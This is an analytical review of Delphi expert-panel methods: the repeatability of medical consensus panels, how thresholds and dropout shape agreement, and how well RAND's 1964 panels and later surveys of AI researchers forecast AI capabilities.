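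The Japanese data could still provide a better test. Yokoo reproduces a page of results with the median date and the middle half of the answers for both rounds. Researchers could select the topics with clear wording, establish when each was first achieved, and compare that date with both medians. This would show whether seeing the other experts' answers had made forecasts two or three decades ahead more accurate.

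## Consensus studies and whether a second panel agrees

Most Delphi studies today produce recommendations, which can't be scored against an outcome. Researchers can still check whether a second panel would reach the same conclusions, whether answers settle from round to round, and how feedback affects agreement. Repeatability matters for forecasts too, because if two panels from the same field give very different dates, at least one must be badly wrong.

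### Parallel panels in medicine

Some of the best evidence on repeatability comes from the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1980s to measure how often doctors overuse or underuse medical procedures. As Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) explain in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, panelists first receive a review of the evidence and a list of patient descriptions. Working alone at home, they rate the procedure for each kind of patient from 1 (the likely harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 can mean that harms and benefits are about equal or that the panelist cannot judge, so two panelists who answer 5 may mean different things.

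The panelists then meet for one or two days, which makes the method a modified Delphi. Each panelist sees the distribution of first-round ratings alongside their own. A moderator, who does not push for consensus, leads a discussion of the cases on which they disagree. The panelists reword descriptions if necessary, then rate every case again individually. The meeting helps separate real clinical disagreement from differences due to fatigue or misunderstanding.

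For *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) recruited three nine-member panels to assess coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three more to assess hysterectomy. They chose the members by stratified random sampling from experts nominated by the relevant specialist societies. The three panels for each procedure then rated the same cases independently.

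| Judgement | Agreement between panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation is inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularisation is necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

The kappa statistic corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose two panels each judge 200 cases and call the procedure inappropriate in 11 of them, but only 6 of these cases are the same. The panels agree on those 6 and on the 184 cases that neither called inappropriate, so they agree 95% of the time. If each had picked its 11 cases at random, they would still have agreed about 89.6% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

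(0.95 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In this invented example, which resembles the revascularisation result, one panel shares only about half of the other's "inappropriate" verdicts. The kappa for necessary procedures is higher even though the raw agreement is slightly lower. This would happen if the panels called the procedure necessary in a larger share of cases, because less of their agreement would then be due to chance.

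Shekelle's team also applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the procedures. The share of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100%, which presumably means that twice as many cases were inappropriate under one panel's criteria as under another's. The share classified as necessary varied by only 20%. The team concluded that the criteria could help to compare groups of patients but should not be used alone to decide an individual patient's care.

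Raw agreement could be just as misleading for AI capabilities. If two panels of researchers were asked whether each of 200 capabilities would arrive within a year, and both answered "no" to nearly all of them, the panels could agree on 95% of the answers and still expect quite different capabilities to arrive.

### Online panels

Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011), in *Conducting Online Expert Panels*, tested a design closer to an ordinary Delphi study. They randomly assigned 119 specialists in healthcare quality to four online panels of 19, 21, 39 and 40, balancing researchers and practitioners. The panelists rated 11 possible features of "continuous quality improvement", a term that studies had used in different ways. They then saw their panel's medians and quartiles, discussed the results anonymously for a week and rated the features again. A feature became part of a panel's definition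 if more than two-thirds of its members rated the feature's importance above 3 out of 5.

Agreement within the panels increased, with the average distance between the ratings and the panel's median falling in 36 of 43 comparisons. But the panels did not come closer to one another. Of the ten features that all four panels rated both times, the panels gave the same verdict on seven before the discussion and five afterwards. The final four-way kappa was 0.36, which the team called fair. The two large panels agreed somewhat more than the two small ones did, with kappas of 0.38 and 0.24.

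The panels also differed in ways their verdicts don't show. All four rejected one feature in both rounds, but support for it fell from 42% to 10% in one small panel and ended between 50% and 59% in the other three.

The drop from seven shared verdicts to five is too small to prove that discussion makes panels disagree more with each other. But it shows that agreement can increase within every panel without making the result more repeatable. Each panel hears its own members' arguments and sees its own median, so four panels may settle on somewhat different answers.

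### Resampling a panel

Because recruiting several panels is expensive, some researchers resample the one they have, a technique called bootstrapping. For a panel of 23, a computer draws 23 answers at random and allows repeats, so one expert's answer may appear three times and another's not at all. It repeats this many times and records how much the average changes.

Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, resampled 23 experts' first-round ratings of 54 items on patient safety. The averages of 1,000 and 2,000 resamples almost exactly matched the original averages, and the team concluded that a panel of 23 similarly trained experts gives stable results.

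This match was almost inevitable, because the average of many resamples always comes close to the average of the original answers. The team was also reassured by a fall in the standard deviation, which for the first item went from 0.57 to 0.12. But 0.57 measures how much individual experts differed, while 0.12 measures how much the average varied between resamples. The fall doesn't depend on what the experts know about patient safety, because 0.12 is just 0.57 divided by the square root of 23.

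The bootstrap can still estimate how much results would vary with random recruitment. For the first item, the original panel's 95% interval ran from 3.39 to 3.88 on a four-point scale. But the bootstrap cannot show what would happen if the organisers recruited other people. About 100 people in the United States met the study's criteria, and the 23 participants came partly through referrals, so the other experts may have had different views. Similarly, if everyone on an AI panel works at one of two laboratories, resampling will never add anyone from elsewhere.

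Recruiting a second panel also tests the later rounds, where a forceful argument may sway one group and never come up in another. Akins's team used only first-round answers, but *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (2023) cites their study as a sign that 23 participants give stable responses "within multiple rounds", and recommends panels of 8 to 23. *From Opinions to Outcomes* (2026) relays similar advice to recruit 10 to 15 people if their backgrounds are alike and up to 20 if they differ, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to form a panel.

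In *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024) report a more informative resampling study. They started with three surveys of 175, 333 and 553 usable respondents, so their small simulated panels could miss opinions held in the full survey. For each panel size, they drew 1,000 random panels and counted how many medians matched those of the full survey.

| Size of simulated panel | Average share of medians that matched |
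|---|---|
| 20 | 67% |
| 40 | 76% |
| 60 | 81% |
| 80 | 84% |
| 200 | 90% |

On this basis, the team recommends 60 to 80 participants for studies with several kinds of stakeholder. But the test counts a median of 7 instead of 8 as a failure even if both would lead to the same recommendation, so a panel of 20 may reach a different conclusion on fewer than a third of the items. The share of items that met a typical consensus rule averaged 67% to 69% at every panel size, although it varied much more among the small panels. A small panel could also approve the usual number of items but choose different ones.

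The team suggests 20 to 30 people for a single stakeholder group. The evidence for this range is weaker, since some simulated panels contained 100 answers drawn from only 29 clinicians. The full surveys were not random samples of their fields either. The study supports the earlier calculation that larger panels are more repeatable, but because the team resampled only first-round ratings, it cannot show whether feedback would bring separate panels closer together.

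### Randomised trials of feedback

A "core outcome set" is a list of results that every clinical trial of a treatment should report. These lists need the support of both patients and health professionals, who often have different priorities. Researchers who develop them have run randomised trials of different kinds of feedback.

Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, studied two such lists, one for colorectal cancer surgery and one for breast reconstruction, as well as a list of information to give patients before surgery for oesophageal cancer. After the first round, some participants saw only their own group's average ratings, and others saw separate averages for patients and professionals. The team kept an item if at least 70% of a group rated it 7 to 9 out of 9 and fewer than 15% rated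 it 1 to 3.

| Study | Agreement on what to keep, own group's ratings shown | Agreement on what to keep, both groups' ratings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer | 65% | 78% |

In all three trials, patients and professionals agreed more when they saw each other's ratings. The oesophageal comparison is less reliable because the percentages cover 29 items for one arm and 51 for the other.

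Participants changed about half of their ratings whichever feedback they saw, except that professionals in the oesophageal study changed over 75%. So the kind of feedback seems to have affected the direction of the changes more than their number. In the colorectal study, patients initially rated passing blood 7 on average, while professionals rated it 5. After feedback, 79% of patients who saw only other patients' ratings rated it as essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' ratings. With a 70% threshold, whether patients kept the item therefore depended on which feedback they saw.

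But participants did not always move towards the other group. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed more highly than patients did, yet patients who saw the professionals' ratings were then less likely to call it essential than patients who did not. The two arms had only 42 and 44 patients, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

*A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, 2018) found no meaningful difference between types of feedback for prostate cancer. Patients and professionals already largely agreed in the first round. Their agreement rose from 91% to 92% when they saw only their own group's ratings, stayed at 90% when they saw the two groups' ratings separately, and rose from 84% to 87% when they saw one combined summary, although the abstract gives that last figure as 84%. Each arm had only about 15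 professionals, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

MacLennan's team also asked participants why they had changed their ratings. Of the 110 who answered, 51% mentioned having time to reflect, while 33% mentioned other people's scores. People may not know what influenced them, but these answers are another reason to include a control group that answers twice without feedback, as some of the accuracy experiments did. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues report in *'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* that feedback also changes scores by encouraging people to consider what matters to others.

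Considering what matters to others is a good reason to revise a list that patients and doctors will share, but a poor reason to revise a forecast, because an AI researcher who moves closer to economists' dates out of consideration for them has learned nothing about when the capability will arrive. Showing each group's answers separately is still useful in forecasting, because it reveals disagreements that the panelists may be able to explain. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, warns that combined feedback hides such disagreements and makes the result depend on how many people come from each group. If laboratory researchers expect a capability around 2030 and academics expect it around 2045, the overall median will depend largely on which group has more panelists.

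Most of these trials cannot show whether answers had settled. In Brookes's trials, ratings moved by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points between the two rounds, and the remaining items then went to a face-to-face meeting. Only another questionnaire could have shown whether the ratings would move again.

### How thresholds and dropout create agreement

A panel can appear to reach consensus without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten researchers expect a capability in 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2035, 2045, 2055 and 2070. If the two with the latest dates leave the study and everyone else repeats their first answer, the range of forecasts shrinks from 41 years to 16.

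| Measure | All ten | The eight who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2032.5 | 2031.5 |
| Interquartile range | 15 years | 4 years |
| Share within 5 years of the median | 70% | 88% |

The panel reaches consensus only because the two sceptics left, whether consensus means an interquartile range of no more than five years or at least 75% of panelists within five years of the median. If the second definition used a threshold of 70%, the panel would already have reached consensus in the first round, and at 90% it would never reach it. The median moves by only one year, so a reader who looked only at the median would not notice how much the range had shrunk.

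Something similar may have happened in one of Khodyakov's panels. In the first phase, 6 of the 13 people who rated one feature (46%) considered it important. In the final phase, 6 of 9 did (67%), and the feature passed. The published totals don't show whether the same six people supported it both times, but the number of supporters did not increase. The rule required more than two-thirds, and 6 of 9 is exactly two-thirds, so the feature passed only because the team treated the threshold as more than 66.6%. Under a strict reading, the number of shared verdicts across the four panels would have fallen from six to five, instead of from seven to five.

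Dropout distorts agreement most when people with unusual views leave. Brookes's team lost 11% to 26% of participants between rounds and cites earlier research in which people with minority opinions were more likely to drop out. In MacLennan's trial, those who left had given similar average scores to those who stayed, but an average over 79 items could hide a minority view on any one of them. Organisers who recalculate the first-round median using only the people who finished should therefore recalculate their measure of consensus the same way.

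Reviews of health research suggest that these problems are common. Niederberger and Spranger (2020), in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, combined the findings of earlier reviews and found no uniform definition of consensus. Many studies did not report their definition clearly, or at all. In one of the reviews, 9% of the studies gave experts no feedback, although feedback is a defining feature of Delphi. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (2025) describes a comparison of three-, five- and nine-point rating scales. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus, and the five-point scale with a 75% cut-off produced the least.

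Reporting standards can make such choices easier to see. ACCORD, a 2024 guideline for reporting consensus methods in biomedicine, was itself developed with a modified Delphi study. MacLennan's team followed a separate standard for core outcome sets. Organisers who publish their consensus threshold in advance cannot choose a convenient one after seeing the answers, though they can still choose a lenient one.

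### Sackman's critique

Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a report for the US Air Force that RAND itself published, had already attacked Delphi on many of these grounds. Sackman compared conventional Delphi with professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people, and concluded that it fell short on sampling, reliability, validity and question design. He objected that organisers had no systematic way of defining experts, asked vague questions, accepted snap judgements on complex issues and presented the combined opinions as predictions. He called the outcome "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

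He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its value, except perhaps to explore a problem informally. But he acknowledged that he had examined about 150 Delphi and related studies, not the whole literature, and had not systematically compared Delphi with other forecasting methods. He called the unreliability of most Delphi results "suggested, but not proven".

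Defenders can reply that many of these faults belong to badly run studies, not the method. Rowe and Wright similarly complain that experiments have often tested simplified versions of Delphi. This is reasonable, but it would excuse any failure unless defenders say in advance what a well-run study requires. The other main reply is that Delphi need not produce consensus. Dalkey expected opinions to remain spread out, the RAND/UCLA manual rules out forcing panelists to agree, and Khodyakov's team did not tell participants to reach consensus. But Brookes's trials show that the choice of feedback alone can change what a panel accepts, so organisers can influence the result without asking anyone to conform.

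Later research has answered some of Sackman's criticisms. His complaint that Delphi had almost no critical literature is out of date. Shekelle's team showed that organisers can define a pool of experts and sample from it, and their kappas of 0.51 to 0.83 are well above chance, so it would be wrong to dismiss every Delphi result as unrepeatable. But those panels met in person and judged familiar medical procedures after reading a review of the evidence. Khodyakov's anonymous online panels, which had a less clearly defined question, showed weaker agreement, with a kappa of 0.36. None of these replications resolves Sackman's criticism about validity.

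Sackman also asked for standard errors, the full range of first-round answers and provision for replication, all of which a small forecasting study could supply. An organiser with twenty AI researchers could randomly divide them into two separate panels of ten and still pool all twenty first-round answers. The organiser could then compare the distance between the two panels' medians before and after feedback. If each panel's range narrowed while the medians moved further apart, the added agreement would reflect each panel's discussion more than the field's knowledge.

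## Delphi panels that have forecast AI

The best-documented small Delphi panel to predict dates for AI capabilities finished its work in early 1964. It expected a machine that could score above 150 on IQ tests by 1990, which was at least three decades too early, and its estimate became less accurate in the last round. Several later Delphi studies of AI did not ask for dates, so there is very little evidence on how accurate such panels are.

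### RAND's long-range forecasting study

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked six panels what would happen over the next 50 years in science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of them worked for or advised RAND. The others included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the mathematician Richard Hamming. A breakdown by profession lists 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists and 14 mathematicians and logicians, but has no category for computing. The automation panel's record is therefore only indirect evidence about what a panel of AI researchers would do.

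The panels returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires per round. The automation panel grew, returning 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in its four rounds. The published percentages imply that 26 people took part at some point, of whom four answered all four questionnaires and 11 answered only one. At least 15 of the 19 people in the final round had therefore missed an earlier one. Changes in this panel's median may have been due as much to newcomers as to people changing their minds.

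In Gordon and Helmer's study, the first questionnaire asked the science panel for inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The organisers reduced the replies to 49 items, including "chemical control over heredity". In the second questionnaire, each panelist spread 100 points over a series of periods that grew longer further into the future, with "never" as the last option. The organisers then worked out the year in which each panelist's running total reached 50.

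The third questionnaire narrowed the item to hereditary defects. It stated that the panelists agreed the development would come but not when, and asked for the years by which they were 50% and 90% sure it would happen. Anyone whose 50% year fell outside a stated period had to give a reason. The fourth questionnaire gave the majority's view that the development would come by 2000, and a minority objection that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which they could not reach, so growing a fetus outside the womb would have to come first. By then the question was only whether control over some defects would be feasible.

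The table shows how the answers changed for this item and for one about the widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to alter personality.

| Questionnaire | Hereditary defects, median | Hereditary defects, middle half | Personality drugs, median | Personality drugs, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 | 1982–2033 | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| Third | 2000 | 1989–2015 | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
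| Fourth | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

The genetic forecast turned out well. In 2000, French doctors reported that they had corrected a severe inherited immune deficiency in infants by adding a working gene to their bone marrow cells. They treated the children after birth, so the minority's objection was wrong.

The forecast for personality drugs is much harder to judge. Its median moved 67 years in two rounds, but the organisers also changed the question. The question was first about the "popular use" of such drugs, but by the end it excluded narcotics and alcohol and required specific changes in personality. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that clearer wording had narrowed the ranges, and they were even less certain why the medians had moved.

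They also chose which items to keep asking about. After the second questionnaire, they judged that the science panel had reached a reasonable consensus on 10 of its 49 items. They asked further questions about 17 of the other 39 and dropped the rest. They acknowledged that they could not know whether opinions on the dropped items would have converged. The automation panel's early list included high-speed pocket computers, but its final list of 25 items did not.

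For the questions that four of the panels answered more than once, the typical interquartile range shrank to about five eighths of its original width. The automation panel converged least, and its typical range shrank only to 73%. Even after convergence, the ranges for items with a median date up to 2020 were on average about as long as the time from the forecast to the median date. If a panel expected something in x years, the middle half of its members typically gave dates between 2x/3 and 5x/3 years away. For an event that a panel in 1964 expected in 2000, this means roughly 1988 to 2024.

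### Checking the automation panel's dates

Gordon and Helmer state the median year for only some of the automation panel's items, but their chart lists all 25 in order of median date. Automatic translation, for example, is listed between items dated 1974 and 1979, so its median must fall between those years. The following table gives a range like this where the exact year is missing.

| Item | Median date | What happened | Verdict |
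|---|---|---|---|
| Automated searches for legal information | 1974–79 | The Lexis search service opened in 1973 | Slightly earlier than expected |
| Language translator with correct grammar | 1974–79 | A Canadian system translated weather bulletins from 1977; Google's general translator became much more fluent in 2016 | On time for a narrow task, about 40 years late for general use |
| Automatic decisions in management and national planning, in widespread use | 1979 | Software took over many routine decisions, with no clear starting date | Impossible to score |
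| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–90 | Research programs did this in the 1970s; American regulators approved a system that diagnoses an eye disease without a doctor in 2018 | On time as a demonstration, 28 to 39 years late in independent use |
| Robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection, in widespread use | 1979–90 | Robot vacuum cleaners became popular after 2002; robots that do general housework are still rare | Late |
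| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | About 2023 at the earliest | At least 33 years late |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020; highways are not automated | Late |
| Extending human intelligence by linking the brain to a computer | 2010 | Implants let some paralysed people control a computer | Not achieved on a strict reading |

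These eight items are a selection, so they can't be used to calculate the panel's overall success rate. They suggest that the panel was better at forecasting information storage and retrieval than machines that can cope with varied language, images or surroundings. A search service can be useful if it finds the words a lawyer types, while a general translator has to handle whatever anyone writes.

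Several of the verdicts depend on how the forecast's wording is read. "Correct grammar" doesn't specify which languages or kinds of text the translator must handle, or whether the translation must be accurate. The Canadian system produced usable French because weather bulletins have a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence. A judge who accepts that system would count the forecast as correct, while one who requires a translator for ordinary letters and newspapers would say that it took about 52 years instead of 10 to 15.

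The RAND question about automated interpretation of medical symptoms didn't specify whether a demonstration would be enough. In a published test, MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers wrote in the 1970s, recommended treatment for serious infections about as well as specialists did, but hospitals never adopted it for routine care. In the last RAND questionnaire, the organisers passed on a minority view that automated interpretation would take more than 25 years, partly because bacteria and viruses adapt, so the standards behind any automatic diagnosis would need continual revision. This objection matters more for a system that doctors rely on every day than for a demonstration.

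One item cannot be checked. The panel expected the "construction on a production line of computers with motivation by education" to happen between 1979 and 1990. Nobody can tell what the panelists would have accepted as a motivated computer, so any verdict would depend mostly on the judge's interpretation. A generous reader, for example, might count neural networks, because they learn from examples.

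### The machine that scores above 150

The IQ item is the most useful one to follow because its answers are available for two rounds and it is close to a modern question about general AI. It began as "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", which had no criterion for deciding whether it had happened. In the third questionnaire, the organisers replaced this with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the fourth, they defined comprehending a test as being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

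| Questionnaire | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 1995 | 1985–2025 |
| Fourth | 1990 | 1984–2000 |

The range shrank from 40 years to 16, but this may overstate how far the panelists' views converged. The added explanation made the task easier, since a machine no longer had to understand anything in a deeper sense. Panelists who had given late dates for that reason could bring them forward without changing their view of technology. The organisers had also passed on a minority's argument that the machine would come sooner because problems such as general pattern recognition would be solved in time. The panel had also grown from 15 people to 19. The published figures don't show how much each of these changes narrowed the range.

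No machine came close to meeting this description in 1990 or 2000. AI models that could answer questions about both text and images became widely available in 2023, so that is about the earliest date a judge could defend. A strict judge might choose a later date, because published test questions may appear in a model's training data and because a score of 150 has a clear meaning only for people, since test designers set the scale by testing people.

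If the date is 2023, the final round made the median less accurate. The machine took 59 years to arrive, while the final median implied 26, a log error of 0.82. The previous round's median implied 31 years, a log error of 0.64. The final round also moved the upper end of the middle half of the answers from 2025 to 2000, which excluded the correct date.

A reader in 1964 would have mistakenly trusted the final answer more than the previous one. The panelists also agreed unusually well on this item. In this study, the range of answers was usually about as long as the time until the event, but this event was forecast to be 26 years away and had a range of 16 years. One item cannot show that feedback usually makes AI forecasts worse, especially when the question changed at the same time.

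The panelists' stated uncertainty was probably too small as well. In three of the panels, including the one on automation, the organisers asked for the year by which each panelist was 90% sure an event would have happened. The wait until the median 90% year was typically 1.8 times as long as the wait until the median 50% year, and usually between 1.6 and 2 times. If the IQ item followed this pattern, its 90% date was about 2011, or 2016 at the latest. One event arriving after its 90% date may be bad luck, since this should happen one time in ten. But general translation arrived even later relative to its 50% date.

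The automation panel gave a median of 2024 for international agreements that would use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone in the world a minimum income or something similar. The middle half of the answers ranged from 2018 to 2100. No such agreement exists in 2026, but a 50% date that passed two years ago is weak evidence against the panel, and at least a quarter of its members answered 2100 or later.

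### Two panels on the same questions

The science panel also forecast when automatic translation would arrive. Judging by the order of items in its chart, its median was between 1971 and 1975. The automation panel's median was between 1974 and 1979. For a link between brain and computer, the science panel's median was 2020 and the automation panel's was 2010.

The two panels' medians were no more than eight years apart for translation and ten years apart for the brain link, but this agreement is not an independent replication. The organisers sent every participant the questionnaires for all six panels, and some people answered for more than one. Both panels were also about 40 years too early on translation, if the relevant event is a general translator.

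The medians for the brain link also don't show how widely the panelists disagreed. The middle half of the science panel's answers ran from 1990 to "never", and the automation panel's ran from 1985 to 2600. With ranges this wide, two panels could have similar medians partly by chance. Gordon and Helmer named this item as an example of disagreement that survived several rounds.

### RAND's look back at its own forecasts

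More than half a century later, Bauman (2020) reviewed the study in a RAND article, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* She concluded that many of the predictions had come true, including automatic translators, artificial organs and the loss of some jobs to robots. She also listed clear misses, such as control over ageing.

Bauman's article is short and informal, and does not compare the predicted dates with the actual ones. She counts translators as a success even though the panels expected them in the 1970s, so the article has the same weakness as the reviews of Japan's surveys. She does consider timing for population, noting that the panel expected about 8 billion people by 2100 but that there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

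In the article, Bauman also wrongly attributes to a single panelist the prediction that people would control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground. Gordon and Helmer's figures show that the science panel's median date for controlling gravity was before 2100, so at least half of those who answered thought it more likely than not by then. The organisers themselves suggested lifting troops as a military use. Much of the panel therefore shared the mistake, so taking the median could not filter it out.

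### What the organisers thought had gone wrong

Gordon and Helmer thought that many, perhaps most, of their study's questions were ambiguous. Some of this ambiguity seemed unavoidable, because exact wording would have read like a legal document and put people off. One panelist commented that people who agreed about every aspect of a technology could still give dates at opposite ends of the range because they had understood the question differently.

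The organisers also conceded that they had not pressed hard enough for the reasons behind minority opinions. Panelists with unusual views were supposed to have a chance to defend them before the rest of the panel, but the organisers had dropped some items too early for this to happen. They thought another round might have been worthwhile, although it would have added another wait between questionnaires. They already considered the two-month waits too long, partly because opinions could change with the news.

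Members of the war prevention panel estimated the probability of a major war within ten years in June 1963 and again in January 1964. Among those who answered both times, nobody raised their estimate, and the median reduction was 20% of the original value. Gordon and Helmer thought that events in the intervening seven months had made the panelists more optimistic. If they were right, someone comparing the first and last answers would have mistaken the effect of those events for an effect of the Delphi procedure.

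#### Hopes and forecasts

Almost all members of the automation panel considered job losses from automation a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, but most thought governments could prevent the worst of it. One respondent disagreed, writing that there was "no relation between level of technology and level of employment".

The panel then rated ten remedies, including retraining, a shorter working week and an earlier retirement age, for how effective, desirable and likely they were. The three sets of ratings were highly correlated. That could be reasonable, since governments may tend to adopt measures that work and that people want, but panelists may also have let their hopes influence their forecasts. The study's data cannot separate these explanations, because everyone who rated likelihood also rated desirability. An organiser who wants both ratings could ask about likelihood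 first, or ask different people about each.

#### Forecasts that depend on effort

The weapons panel handled uncertainty about policy better. Its members gave one date for each weapon assuming that current policies continued, and another assuming a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, they expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. In the last round they also gave an unconditional date, for which they had to guess whether such a programme would happen. The ranges for the unconditional forecasts were typically about 1.4 times as wide as for the conditional ones.

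The reasoning behind a 1964 panelist's forecast of machine translation would have been easier to check if the panelist had given separate dates for continued and reduced funding, although only one of those conditions could occur. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machines translated more slowly and less accurately than people, and at greater cost. Funding in the United States then fell sharply. The panelist might have been wrong about the difficulty of translation, the money governments would spend on it, or both, and a single date does not show which.

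#### Forecasts that change the outcome

One panelist objected that publishing a forecast might change what happens. Announcing that a technology is close could attract funding and speed up its development, while warning of an event could lead people to prevent it. Some thought this made an honest forecast logically impossible, because panelists would have to predict the effect of their own prediction.

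Gordon and Helmer answered with a short piece of mathematics. Let f(x) be the probability that an event will happen if the panel announces that its probability is x. If the announcement has no effect, f(x) is the same for every x. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, f(x) rises with x, and if it is self-defeating, f(x) falls. A consistent forecast is a value at which the announcement turns out to be right, so that

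f(x) = x

Let f(x) be the probability that results when a panel announces a forecast of x. If f has no jumps, at least one forecast will match the probability it produces. Suppose a panelist believes that optimistic forecasts of some AI capability attract investors, so that f(x) = 0.3 + 0.4x. Announcing 50% then produces a probability of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 50%. A self-defeating forecast has exactly one such value, but a self-fulfilling one may have several, so two panels could publish different probabilities and each be right about the effect of its own announcement.

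The argument shows that an honest forecast is possible, but panelists would still need to know how people will react to find it. Gordon and Helmer doubted that their own study would affect history, but they took more seriously the possibility that a panelist might slant an answer to influence events. Anonymity does not prevent this and may make it easier, since nobody can connect the answer to the person who gave it.

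### Panels of AI experts

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, ran a Delphi study that comes closer to a modern AI panel. All their panelists were experts in artificial intelligence. The organisers, who worked at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, divided the field into areas and described hypothetical products that progress might lead to. The experts then forecast when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be commercially available.

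Asking for both dates removes an ambiguity that affects much of the 1964 study. MYCIN, for instance, could count as a prototype of automated medical advice in the 1970s, even though hospitals did not use it. The two dates would also show whether a panel had misjudged the research or the time it takes to turn research into a product. Anyone judging the forecasts would still need a rule for what counts as a prototype, because researchers can often build something that works on a few chosen examples.

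Describing the products in advance lets every panelist estimate a date for the same thing, but it leaves less room for ideas that the organisers have not thought of. In the RAND study, the panelists suggested the items, and their idea of computers as "colleagues" of human researchers surprised the organisers. The experts in the 1973 study also judged whether the products' applications were possible and desirable, so their hopes may have influenced their forecasts, as with RAND's automation panel.

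The slightly earlier *Study of Advanced Applications* (1971) used Delphi to forecast when various uses of data processing would be common and what computing capabilities they would require. It took the point of view of users and set technological constraints aside, so its dates are largely forecasts of demand. If an application is not common by its forecast date, it is difficult to tell whether the panel misjudged what people wanted or the technology was not ready.

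Several recent projects have used Delphi with AI experts for purposes other than forecasting capability timelines. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked leading researchers what a research agenda for forecasting AI progress should include, which produced a list of priorities but no dates for capabilities. In a study that appeared in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues put three rounds of questions about AI risks to 272 experts, many times the size of a typical small panel. However, agreement about how serious a risk is is not a forecast of when AI will be able to do something. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, ran a small pilot in 2025 on the effects of faster AI research. This is closer to capability timelines, but a forecast of what faster research would lead to does not tell us when research will speed up.

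There are few Delphi studies of AI. A 2025 review by Alon and colleagues covered 13. One-round surveys of AI researchers have collected far more predicted dates, and larger projects such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have gathered forecasts that can be checked sooner.

No one appears to have used a stated rule to score the dates that any small Delphi panel of AI researchers forecast for AI capabilities. The checks on RAND's automation panel come closest, but they cover only selected, loosely worded items from one 1960s panel, and most of its members were not AI researchers. The IQ machine is the only item for which forecasts from two successive rounds can be compared with an approximate date of arrival, and the earlier round's forecast was more accurate.

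## Surveys of AI researchers and what moves their dates

One-round surveys of AI researchers involve no feedback, but they show where a Delphi panel's answers might start. Those answers depend heavily on the question. In 2023, researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two questions about almost the same event, and the expected wait in answers to one question doubled when the organisers asked for probabilities instead of years.

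The main series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. Both surveys repeated most of the questions from a 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). A fourth survey followed in December 2024.

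### Every task and every occupation

The surveys define "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They define "full automation of labour" as the point when people could build machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider whether this would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

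Full automation should come no later than HLMI. An occupation consists of tasks, including the task of fitting the others together, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's probabilities and averaged the curves. In the 2023 survey, the average reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI but not until 2116 for full automation. Even the dates for automating two single occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, were later than the date for HLMI.

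Grace and colleagues assigned questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the people who answered. The team does not know what caused it, but points out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about full automation, respondents forecast the automation of four specific occupations and named another that they expected to be among the last automated. They named jobs in computing and mathematics most often, so many may have had work like their own in mind.

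Full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models. That would explain a later date for full automation, but survey respondents were told to ignore adoption. Some may have considered it anyway.

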